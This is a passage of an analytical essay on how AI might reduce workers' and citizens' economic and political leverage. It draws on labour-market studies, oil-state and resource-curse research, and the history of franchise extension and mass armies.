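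Nobody can say exactly how much of this comes from AI, but the spending on AI is easy to see. Net imports of large computers, the category that covers AI servers, were about $50 billion a year until 2023. By the summer of 2026 they had reached an annual rate of $450 billion, according to figures that Roytburg cites from the economist Joseph Politano. That money goes to the makers of chips and servers. Cloud companies then rent the machines' computing power to AI developers and other firms, and electricity suppliers charge for running them. Builders also gain. A manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres.

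Much of this income comes from investors and companies that expect AI to earn money later, so it reflects their hopes as much as what AI already produces. A good part of it also leaves the country. When an American company buys an imported server, the purchase counts as investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import, so American GDP doesn't change. The server raises GDP only when somebody uses it to produce something.

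Daco compares the boom to the railways and to the internet in the 1990s, when a few large companies captured most of the early gains. Cheaper software then raised productivity throughout the economy in the 1990s, and wages then rose too. AI could spread just as quickly but raise wages much less if, unlike that software, it replaces its users.

### Fewer openings for young office workers

The most detailed evidence about who is losing work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study by three Stanford economists that uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They revised it in August 2026 with records up to June of that year, covering millions of workers. The main sample in an earlier version had 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, according to Silicon Canals. The economists rank occupations by their exposure to AI,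 meaning how much of the work AI could help with or do, and divide them into five groups. They then compare workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed.

*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of a revised study, reports no general loss of jobs to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and base pay hardly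 changed.

About half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a physiotherapist instead, employment falls in one group and rises in the other. Both changes widen the gap, even though the graduate has a job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work. However, the gap shrinks when the economists account for education, some of it began to open before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's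 records than in national surveys. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had estimated a 16 per cent decline after allowing for each firm's overall changes in employment. With the newer data, estimates of this kind still show a decline but depend more on the method used. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the evidence does not justify attributing all 19 per cent to it.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. The researchers estimate that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, it would have reached about 33.4 million jobs by now. The actual number is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers stress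 that companies never hired the missing 1.5 million workers, rather than laying them off. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

The report adds that higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The timing supports this explanation. Employment in finance, insurance, information and business services has been falling since late 2022, according to Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), and hardly any company could have replaced staff with generative AI by then. AI may have prolonged the decline, but it is unlikely to have started it. These industries produce over 40 per cent of GDP, and their output has kept growing as their workforce has shrunk, as the first step of the argument predicts.

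Job advertisements for beginning software developers fell by 27 per cent in four years while senior developers' pay jumped, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code, reported in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI looks like a substitute for beginners and a complement to the people who used to supervise them. Senior developers may not keep this advantage, because companies that train fewer beginners will have fewer senior developers in ten years and a strong reason to automate the senior work too.

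*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, measures exposure by what people use the AI model Claude for. It compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and finds that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7 per cent lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford economists find almost the reverse. Age may explain part of the difference, since a fall in jobs for people in their early twenties can be hidden in the total for a whole occupation. The disagreement about pay is harder to explain, and it matters because lower pay and fewer openings weaken different groups of workers.

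#### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2025, employers cited AI for 54,694 of 1,170,821 cuts, or less than 5 per cent (BenefitsPRO, 2025). Closures accounted for 178,531 and restructuring for 128,255 (*Challenger Report*, 2025). By March 2026 AI was the leading reason, accounting for 15,341 cuts, or 25 per cent of that month's total (Trading Economics, *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*). In May employers cited it for 38,579 of 97,006 cuts, or 40 per cent (CME Group, 2026).

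The rise is striking, but total announced job cuts were 43 per cent lower in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier. Employers also choose which reason to give. A company that hired too many people in 2022 may prefer to tell shareholders that AI has made it more efficient. But these counts leave out what seems to be AI's main effect on employment, reduced hiring, because companies don't announce decisions not to hire.

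None of these effects is clearly large enough to explain the fall in the labour share, which was about 1.2 percentage points in the latest year alone. Edlich and Slok estimate that AI costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year in pay, or about 0.1 per cent of the nonfarm business sector's output. If AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, and each would have paid $100,000, the lost pay would be $150 billion, or 0.6 per cent of output. This is probably too high, since many of the people who would have held those jobs will have found other work.

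### Hospitals, building sites and factories

Physical and caring work has changed much less. In one monthly jobs report described by Quartz, about 124,000 of some 130,000 new jobs were in health care and related care work. In *Workforce in motion*, a study by the consulting firm McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect much of the job growth over the next decade to be in health care, construction and management, with declines in office support, sales and transport. They estimate that 6 to 16 million workers may have to change occupation.

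Factories have used robots for decades, but there is no sign in the productivity figures that AI is about to transform manufacturing. Output per hour in the sector was 0.1 per cent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with a long-term rate of 2 per cent. Factory workers' hours rose by 0.9 per cent over the year.

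Physical work lags partly because machines are harder to copy than software. An AI system that can answer one of an insurer's letters can answer all of them at once, but somebody would have to build, deliver and maintain a repair machine for every roof under repair. Another reason is that AI learns mostly from what people have written down, which covers the rules of accounting better than the skill of plastering a ceiling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has fallen among young workers whose jobs rely on formal, documented knowledge, and has risen among experienced workers whose jobs rely on knowledge that people acquire through practice.

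Graduates have more to worry about than usual, partly because fewer of them do physical work. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), among workers aged 22 to 27, 21.5 per cent of those without a degree are in farming, construction, installation or production jobs, compared with 4.3 per cent of graduates. Physical work protects those without a degree from AI, but this protection could end quickly if robots became cheap and dexterous. Until then, full automation, which includes physical tasks, will remain a long way off.

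### Employers' power and the pace of change

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening* (March 2024), Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions, blame weak pay on policy decisions rather than technology. They argue that decisions such as weakening unions and letting the federal minimum wage lose value gave employers too much power over workers. This could explain a decline that began two decades before ChatGPT, and more recent events fit it too. For nearly a year, the National Labor Relations Board, which protects the right to organise, had too few members to issue decisions, and it oversaw 30 per cent fewer union elections in 2025 than in 2024, according to Popular Information.

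AI is a better explanation than employers' power for who is failing to find work. A lower minimum wage mostly hurts low-paid workers, and weaker unions hurt members of every age. Neither explains why employment would fall among 23-year-olds in software and customer service but not among their older colleagues.

The two explanations are also compatible. AI can reduce the amount of work that a call centre needs, while the staff's bargaining power determines whether the savings go to shareholders or into higher pay and shorter hours. But the staff can bargain only while the call centre needs some of them. Stronger unions would therefore help most while AI remains a partial substitute for people, and less as it became a complete one.

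Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, argue that the pace of the shift will depend more on changes in organisations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to decide who is liable for the system's mistakes, retrain staff and change procedures. Employers' experience supports this. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32 per cent of respondents in one McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14 per cent said that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

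Organisations that adapt slowly delay the shift of output from human labour to AI but don't prevent it. A new company that starts with AI has no staff to retrain and no old procedures to replace, so it could take customers from a slower established rival. How long the delay lasts depends on how easily such companies can enter an industry. They can probably enter software much more easily than hospital care, where they would need licences, buildings and patients' trust.

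### Does AI already produce most output?

No official statistic measures how much of the economy's output comes from AI. The national accounts record what a law firm earns, but not whether a lawyer or an AI system wrote the contract. The labour share is a poor substitute because tariffs or weaker unions can also lower it, and in the earlier worked example it was still about 50 per cent after machines had taken over 99 per cent of tasks.

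Output per hour is more informative, because in that example the economy came to produce about 50 times as much with the same number of workers. American output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, barely faster than the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. At that rate it takes 30 years to double. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but it often jumps for a quarter and then slows again.

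People also work about as much as before, with hours in the nonfarm business sector up 0.2 per cent in the year to the third quarter. The American economy is therefore still very far from the one Restrepo predicts, in which hardly anyone would notice if people stopped working. Offices have moved closest to it, since their output has grown while their workforce has shrunk, but they still employ about 32 million people.

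## Oil states: governments that do not need taxpayers

Governments need people's work partly because they tax it. The 32 million Americans who still work in offices pay income tax, as nurses and builders do, so a government that wants more revenue has a reason to keep them all educated, healthy and employed. If AI did their work, that reason would weaken. No country has replaced its workers with AI on that scale, but many governments already get much of their money from oil, gas or minerals. These countries offer the closest test of one part of the third step, the claim that a government listens to people less when it no longer needs their taxes.

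### How oil money changes a government's incentives

A rentier state is funded mainly by income from a resource rather than by taxes on its people's work. The name comes from "rent", which economists use to mean income beyond the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract and sells for $70, the remaining $60 is rent.

Suppose a government without oil raises $10 billion a year by taxing wages of $40 billion at 25 per cent. Better schools that raised everyone's wages by a tenth would bring in another $1 billion a year, so even a government that cared only about money would pay $500 million a year for them. Then suppose a state oil company starts to earn $9 billion a year and the government cuts the tax rate to 2.5 per cent. The same schools would bring in only $100 million a year, so the government would lose money on them. It could keep the old tax rate and collect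 both incomes, but low taxes are an easy way to keep people content.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes three ways oil might keep a country undemocratic. In the "rentier effect", people who pay little tax have less reason to ask what the government does with it, and the government can use oil money to reward its supporters and to stop businesses and civic groups from becoming independent of it. In the "repression effect", oil money also pays for soldiers and police. During an oil boom in the 1990s, for example, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. In the "modernisation effect", oil can make a country richer without drawing many people into factories and offices, where they would acquire skills that give them bargaining power.

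The idea that taxation leads to representation comes mainly from the history of England and France, where rulers had to bargain with the people they wanted to tax, and it may not hold everywhere. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy. Jordan is a possible counterexample, because demands for representation grew there in the 1980s, when income from foreign aid and workers abroad fell.

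### The intelligence curse

Many countries with valuable resources grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries without them, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their 2025 series *The Intelligence Curse* after it. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Once states and companies have built and deployed AGI, Drago and Laine write, "they will lose their incentives to invest in people". Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and their business customers, and would get nothing back from spending on schools or unemployment benefits. Employers would have no reason to train or keep staff.

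Drago and Laine doubt that demand for services performed by humans would protect people. Parents might insist on human teachers, but nobody in power would have an incentive to fund the schools.

If a government came to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that could be a sign that the resource curse was taking hold. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

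The earlier worked example shows how a government could come to rely little on taxing wages without planning to. Suppose its only taxes are 30 per cent on wages and 15 per cent on the income of capital owners. While labour receives 60 per cent of income, wages supply three-quarters of revenue. If capital grows a hundredfold, with an elasticity of 2, labour's share of income falls to 13 per cent and wages supply 23 per cent of revenue. In Saudi Arabia, all sources other than oil supply about the same share of revenue.

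However, total wages in that example are 4.6 times as high as before, so the government collects 4.6 times as much tax from workers. Schools that raised wages by a tenth would therefore bring in more tax than they used to. A fall in workers' share of revenue does not by itself remove the incentive to invest in them. That incentive disappears only if education stops raising wages, if the government stops taxing wages, or if the same money earns far more when spent on compute. Drago and Laine's argument is about AI that does every job better and more cheaply than people, which would quite likely meet the first and third conditions. The argument is much less convincing for the decades that might come before such AI.

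Their main example of the resource curse, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weaker evidence than comparisons of many countries. The country has over $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, and nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and a long history of war explains much of the poverty.

### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

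Ross used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted a country's democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ross allowed for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was one of the rich Western democracies. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where they were about 45 per cent of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to them rather than to the state.

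Oil lowered the score more in poor countries. Ross's estimates imply that in a country of 20 million people, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per head were $800 a year, but by 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

The evidence for the tax mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, by about 0.2 points for every ten percentage points of revenue. But when Ross controlled for these taxes, the effect of oil shrank by only 17 per cent, and their influence faded within two or three years. Government spending accounted for about another 7 per cent and military spending for about 6 per cent, which left most of the effect unexplained. Ross's measure also combines taxes on company profits with taxes on people, so it cannot show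 whether a government that relied on the profits of a few AI companies would behave like an oil state.

Oil states also differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. When Ross added a variable for the Middle East, the estimated effect of oil fell by 40 per cent. Country fixed effects can remove such differences, if they are permanent, by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant under this method.

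Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used the same method in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), with data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil makes countries less democratic. They also looked individually at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income grew, eight seemed to become less democratic, 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

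Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per head before 1918, and that only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil harms democracy by enriching governments, the harm should appear only after that. The yearly chance that a country became democratic changed as this predicts:

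| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Oil producers (over $100 per head) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981 to 2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil has a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, compared with 29 per cent for an oil producer and about 15 per cent for a country that produces more than $500 worth of oil per head.

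Andersen and Ross also criticise Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 countries because it had no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much more, so oil states might have democratised faster without oil.

This explains the disagreement well but leaves some doubt about the cause. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove the seizure of oil profits was responsible, and much else changed around 1980, including the price of oil. The effect is also modest when they compare each country with itself over time. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they assume that the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume 1984. But Lall reanalysed the question with a better treatment of missing data and also found that oil hindered democracy after the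 nationalisations and not before. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and considers the evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer to be robust.

Latin America seems to be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbours. Dunning argues that rich people in very unequal countries resist democracy because they fear that the poor majority will tax them, and that oil money eases this fear by paying for public services. AI would probably have the opposite effect, because the rich would own it and voters could get a share of its income only by taxing them.

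### Norway, Botswana and Equatorial Guinea

When companies found large amounts of oil under the North Sea in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, honest courts and a critical press. Its citizens already had the means to control what the government did with the oil money. The government has saved much of it in a public fund, now worth more than $300,000 per person.

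Botswana held its first national election in 1965, became independent in 1966 and discovered its first major diamond deposit in 1967. In 1995 its mineral exports were worth 35 per cent of GDP, a slightly larger share than Saudi Arabia's oil exports and far more than the 13 per cent for Norway's. Botswana has nevertheless held regular elections since independence.

The dictator Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, before the country's large offshore oil fields started production in the 1990s. His small circle controls the oil money. Between 1995 and 2014, resource income was slightly above $8,000 per head, but most people remained extremely poor. In 2010, 109 of every 1,000 children died young, compared with an average of 89 in sub-Saharan Africa.

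Not every oil autocracy is as neglectful. Oman had about the same resource income per head and was also ruled by one autocrat for decades, yet it cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute differences like this to how much rulers fear losing power. Omanis were far better off than Equatoguineans, but neither population could vote its ruler out. Oil income lets an autocrat choose between generosity and neglect.

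Oil seems to do less harm to democracy where democracy came first, which offers some reassurance to countries that are already democracies. Andersen and Ross note that, according to other studies, oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. Drago and Laine cite a similar finding by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Governments also find it harder to withdraw a public service that voters already use, such as a school that thousands of their children attend, than never to provide it.

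However, these democracies never stopped needing their people. Norway gets about 70 per cent of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries, hospitals and army. Its experience shows that good institutions can manage a large windfall, but gives little evidence about whether they would survive if the government could do without people's work altogether.

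Botswana is a harder test because it relied much more on minerals. Its voters did not remove the governing party until 2024, after a slump in diamond sales had left the government with less money to spend on winning support. Venezuela shows that elections are not a permanent protection. It held competitive elections from 1958, with oil as its main export throughout, but lost its democracy in the 21st century.

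Both successes also had time to adapt. Norway's oil income grew over decades, so parliament could correct its early mistakes. Drago and Laine think that few countries are governed well enough to copy Norway, and that it would be even harder for a country to become that well governed quickly.

### How AI income differs from oil income

Ross quotes the economist Hazem Beblawi's strict definition of a rentier state: foreigners pay the rent, the money goes directly to the state, and only a few people produce it. AI could easily meet the last condition, since a company can serve millions of customers with a small staff. It is less likely to meet the other two.

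Most governments own the oil under their territory, but private companies own the leading AI systems. A government would receive AI income only through taxes or through shares it bought or seized. Private ownership could therefore prevent the resource curse in its usual form. Oil did no visible harm to democracy while foreign companies kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross cite research by Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who conclude that oil is harmful only where the government dominates the industry.

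But private ownership would not restore the leverage workers had as taxpayers. If five AI companies paid half of a country's taxes, the government would have to worry about what those companies wanted, much as it now worries about what millions of taxpayers want. Oil money has mostly strengthened rulers against everyone else, whereas AI money might strengthen the owners of a few companies against both the ruler and the public, unless the government took control of the companies.

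An oil field also cannot move, which is partly why governments in the 1970s could take nearly all the profit. A data centre is hard to move too, but its owner can build the next one abroad and often report profits in a low-tax country. Unlike oil, which brings in money wherever it lies, a data centre earns nothing without chips, electricity and customers. A government that tried to take 98 per cent of AI profits might have little left to tax after a few years.

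One country may therefore lose the tax on wages while another gains the tax on AI profits. Suppose a country's insurers pay 1,000 clerks $10,000 a year each, and the government collects $2 million by taxing those wages at 20 per cent. The insurers then replace the clerks with a foreign AI service that costs $3 million a year. If they keep the $7 million they save, and the government taxes their profits at 30 per cent, it collects $2.1 million, which covers the lost wage tax. If competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, the government loses most or all of the $2 million, and any tax on the AI company's profit goes to a government abroad.

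The intelligence curse mainly threatens people in countries where AI companies pay their taxes. A country without that revenue would not become a rentier state. Its government would need its remaining taxpayers more than ever, and its citizens would have to worry that the state could not afford to help them, rather than that it was rich enough to ignore them.

A fully automated state would depend on people even less than Saudi Arabia does. Oil states still need some workers to drill wells, run ports, staff the government and serve in the army, and full automation would remove that need. Oil exporters also need foreign buyers, and soon run out of money without them. A fully automated state might not need foreign buyers, since it could use AI to produce what it wanted at home.

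Drago and Laine add that oil states have a reason to develop their people's skills, because the oil may run out or the world may stop buying it. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan, for example, is meant to encourage industries other than oil. AI does not run out, so a government that got its revenue from AI would have less reason to prepare an alternative.

### Drago's replies to critics

Some readers of Drago's original essay objected that AI is nothing like a resource. Oil keeps its value in the ground, they argued, but an AI company that stops improving its systems soon loses customers to rivals, so it can't just collect rent. Others pointed out that AI, unlike oil, might develop its own aims. Drago replied to this second objection that AGI would create incentives similar to those of the resource curse, not that it would literally behave like a resource. Drago also expects powerful actors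 to build AI that does what they ask, because companies would not want to buy systems that refused to help them concentrate wealth or power.

This reply also partly answers the first objection. If competition kept AI companies' profits small, governments would have little AI income to tax, so there might be no rentier state. But workers replaced by AI would still pay little tax.

Other critics doubt that rulers are as selfish as the theory assumes. Many politicians do want to help people, and help would cost less as AI made goods cheaper, so a few generous people in power might be enough to keep everyone comfortable. This is plausible, and even an autocrat may spend heavily on public health, as happened in Oman. But governments can also withdraw help. In 2021 the United States expanded its tax credit for families with children, which lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty. Congress then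 let the expansion lapse, even though the parents could vote and most of them worked. People with neither votes nor jobs could rely on such help even less.

Drago and Laine consider whether autocracies could follow Oman's example, with rulers who provide welfare because they fear a revolt. They object that the ruler would still have no economic reason to invest in people, could return to repression at any time, and might stop fearing revolts once AI could detect plots and drones could defeat an uprising. The last objection is the most serious, and it concerns soldiers and police more than taxes.

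## Strikes, mass armies and the vote: when rulers needed people

Taxes are only one reason for rulers to care what people want. People can also stop working, refuse to serve as soldiers, or revolt, and rulers who felt no obligation to them have made concessions because they feared this. The third step of the argument is that AI would weaken these threats too.

If an economy produces 100 units a day and a general strike would stop 60 of them, the owners would pay up to 60 units a day to end it. If automation leaves only 5 units that depend on people, the owners would pay at most 5. How much the strikers get within that limit depends on which side can hold out longer.

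The owners might also break the strike. If police could force people back to work at a cost of 20 units a day, the owners would pay the strikers no more than 20, even if the strike stopped 60 units of output a day. Strikers can therefore win no more than the value of the output they can stop or the cost of repressing them, whichever is smaller. Using machines for the work reduces the output that strikers can stop, while using them for policing makes repression less expensive.

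Automation affects a revolt differently from a strike. Rebels want to take over the factories, and factories that run without workers would be even more valuable to them than ordinary ones. A revolt becomes hopeless only when machines can defend the government.

### Why a promise of money was not enough

Most Western countries gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, even though the rich people who governed could expect the new voters to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that these rulers extended the vote to prevent revolutions. Paying the poor would have cost the rich less than sharing power, so the paper uses a model to explain why payments often weren't enough.

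In the model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor could gain from a revolution only in some years, perhaps after a lost war or a slump. A revolution would give them the country's capital but destroy part of it. When revolt is possible, the rich can offer transfers, but everyone knows they will stop paying once the danger has passed. If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor majority sets the taxes from then on, even in quiet years.

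For example, suppose a worker earns 10 units a year, would have 15 with the largest transfers the rich could make, and would have 13 after a revolution. People value next year's income 10 per cent less than this year's, and revolt is possible in a fraction q of years. When revolt is possible, transfers that last only as long as the danger are worth as much to the worker as a steady income of 10.5 + 4.5q. If the chance to revolt comes in one year out of five, this is 11.4, which is less than 13, so the worker would revolt. The rich can prevent this only by extending the vote, which is worth 15 to the worker. If the chance comes in four years out of five, the transfers are worth 14.1, and the rich can keep power by paying them.

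This means workers who can threaten a revolt at almost any time may get money without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its government responded with a welfare state, and full democracy arrived only in 1919, after defeat in the First World War. Britain and France, where unions and socialist parties were weaker, extended the vote earlier.

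Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of riots. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". After riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866, another Reform Act increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Redistribution came later, as the model predicts. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900.

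If a revolt could never succeed, the rich in the model would neither pay the poor nor share power with them. The model also implies that greater inequality makes revolution more tempting, because the poor have more to gain. Automation could therefore give people a stronger reason to revolt while taking away their means to do it, and the outcome would depend heavily on which happened first.

### Testing the theory with revolutions abroad

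Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence comes mainly from four countries, and historians can interpret the motives of nineteenth-century politicians differently. A statistical test needs a measure of how threatened rulers felt, which nobody recorded. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a substitute. A revolution in Paris doesn't itself change who can vote in Copenhagen, but it can encourage Danish radicals and frighten the Danish king. In March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, the king made hasty concessions, including a wider franchise.

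Aidt and Jensen identified 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 largest in their main analysis. In one test, they tracked the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries. In another, which can include a wider group of 21 countries, they estimated how likely a country was to extend the vote in a given year. They allowed for other possible causes, such as income, education, urbanisation and war.

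Each extra revolution in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a reform. If the chance of a reform in an ordinary year is 4 per cent, a 75 per cent increase in the odds would raise it to about 6.8 per cent. The effect was stronger where the revolution was nearby or the languages were related, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. The article also reports a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. *Conquered or Granted?*, which uses worldwide data, likewise concludes that poorer classes won the vote by threatening revolution.

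Aidt and Jensen calculate that hidden differences between countries could explain the whole link only if they mattered at least 2.5 times as much as all the measured factors combined. It is harder to rule out that foreign revolutions worked partly by making democracy look attractive, not only by frightening rulers.

Frightened rulers also tended to give away as little as they could. After the 1832 Act, 813,000 people in Britain could vote and about 23 million could not. Fear of revolt seems to have been a real cause of democracy, but it usually extended the vote to only some people at a time. If the threat had disappeared partway through, most people might have been left without a vote.

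### Armies of millions

Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compiled the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to find out why armies became so large. They think railways mattered more than the French Revolution, which many political scientists credit because it introduced the idea that a whole nation should take up arms.

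Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed. Horses could pull supply wagons, but they also ate a great deal. Napoleon's famously fast armies kept moving partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could supply millions of soldiers, and the telegraph let generals command them. States could then field armies of 10 per cent or more of their population, which meant recruiting from the middle and upper classes as well as the poor.

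The researchers looked for lasting changes in army size after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when an army first made major use of railways in combat; and 1970, an important year in the development of cruise missiles. They found a large increase after 1859, a decrease after 1970 and no significant change after 1789. The 1859 effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for the length of each country's railways, and the same happened to the 1970 effect when they accounted for whether each country had cruise missiles. The results held when the researchers predicted each country's railway network from those of its smaller neighbours, which they did because governments might have built railways to prepare for large wars.

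People who risked their lives for a state could ask for something in return. Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites who needed conscripts provided more public goods and took less for themselves (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). These elites also used nation-building to make their populations more alike, so part of their response was persuasion rather than concession. Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war led to wider voting rights.

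Mass armies can't explain every reform. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 but had no conscription until 1916, and France gave all men the vote in 1848, before any army had made much use of railways. The explanation fits the reforms at the end of the First World War better, although neutral Sweden also became a democracy then.

The decline of mass armies is a useful test of the third step, because technology has already made people much less necessary as soldiers. Democracy did not retreat as a result, and countries without much oil became democratic more often after 1980 than before. People can evidently lose one source of leverage without losing the vote. But governments needed their work and taxes throughout this period, so the test is weak evidence about a state that needs neither.

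### Other causes of democracy

British women are the clearest example of people who won the vote without being able to threaten a revolution. Suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think they could have overthrown the state, and attribute women's suffrage mostly to changing values. *Conquered or Granted?* attributes it to competition between parties for votes. Either explanation is good news for people with little leverage, because it means that rulers sometimes share power for reasons other than fear of revolution.

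Party competition is a less convincing explanation for why working men got the vote. The Earl of Derby's Conservative government passed the 1867 Act, and the party lost the next election. The Act increased the number of voters by 45 per cent in the counties, where Conservatives were strong, and by 145 per cent in the towns, where they were weaker.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries with many privately owned guns are no more likely to be democratic, and well-armed Libyans still needed NATO air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But this is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because the revolts they describe depended more on crowds, strikes and disloyal soldiers than on private guns.

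Von Knebel gives more weight to economic growth, the need for soldiers and the value of educated workers. Growth made elites less afraid of democracy where it reduced inequality, and where elites held wealth they could move abroad to escape high taxes. Once established, democracies grew richer and won most of their wars. One study found that GDP per head rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic. Autocrats often made bad decisions because they lacked reliable information.

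AI would affect these other causes too. If machines did the work, educated workers would no longer make a country richer, and Von Knebel notes that AI could also help autocrats process information. Of these causes, changing values and party competition depend least on people being useful.

### Machines in place of soldiers, police and officials

Taking or keeping power by force has required many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. In 1918, parts of the German army mutinied and the monarchy fell. In March 1920, soldiers trying to overthrow the new republic occupied Berlin, but workers held a general strike, many officials refused to follow orders, and the coup collapsed within days.

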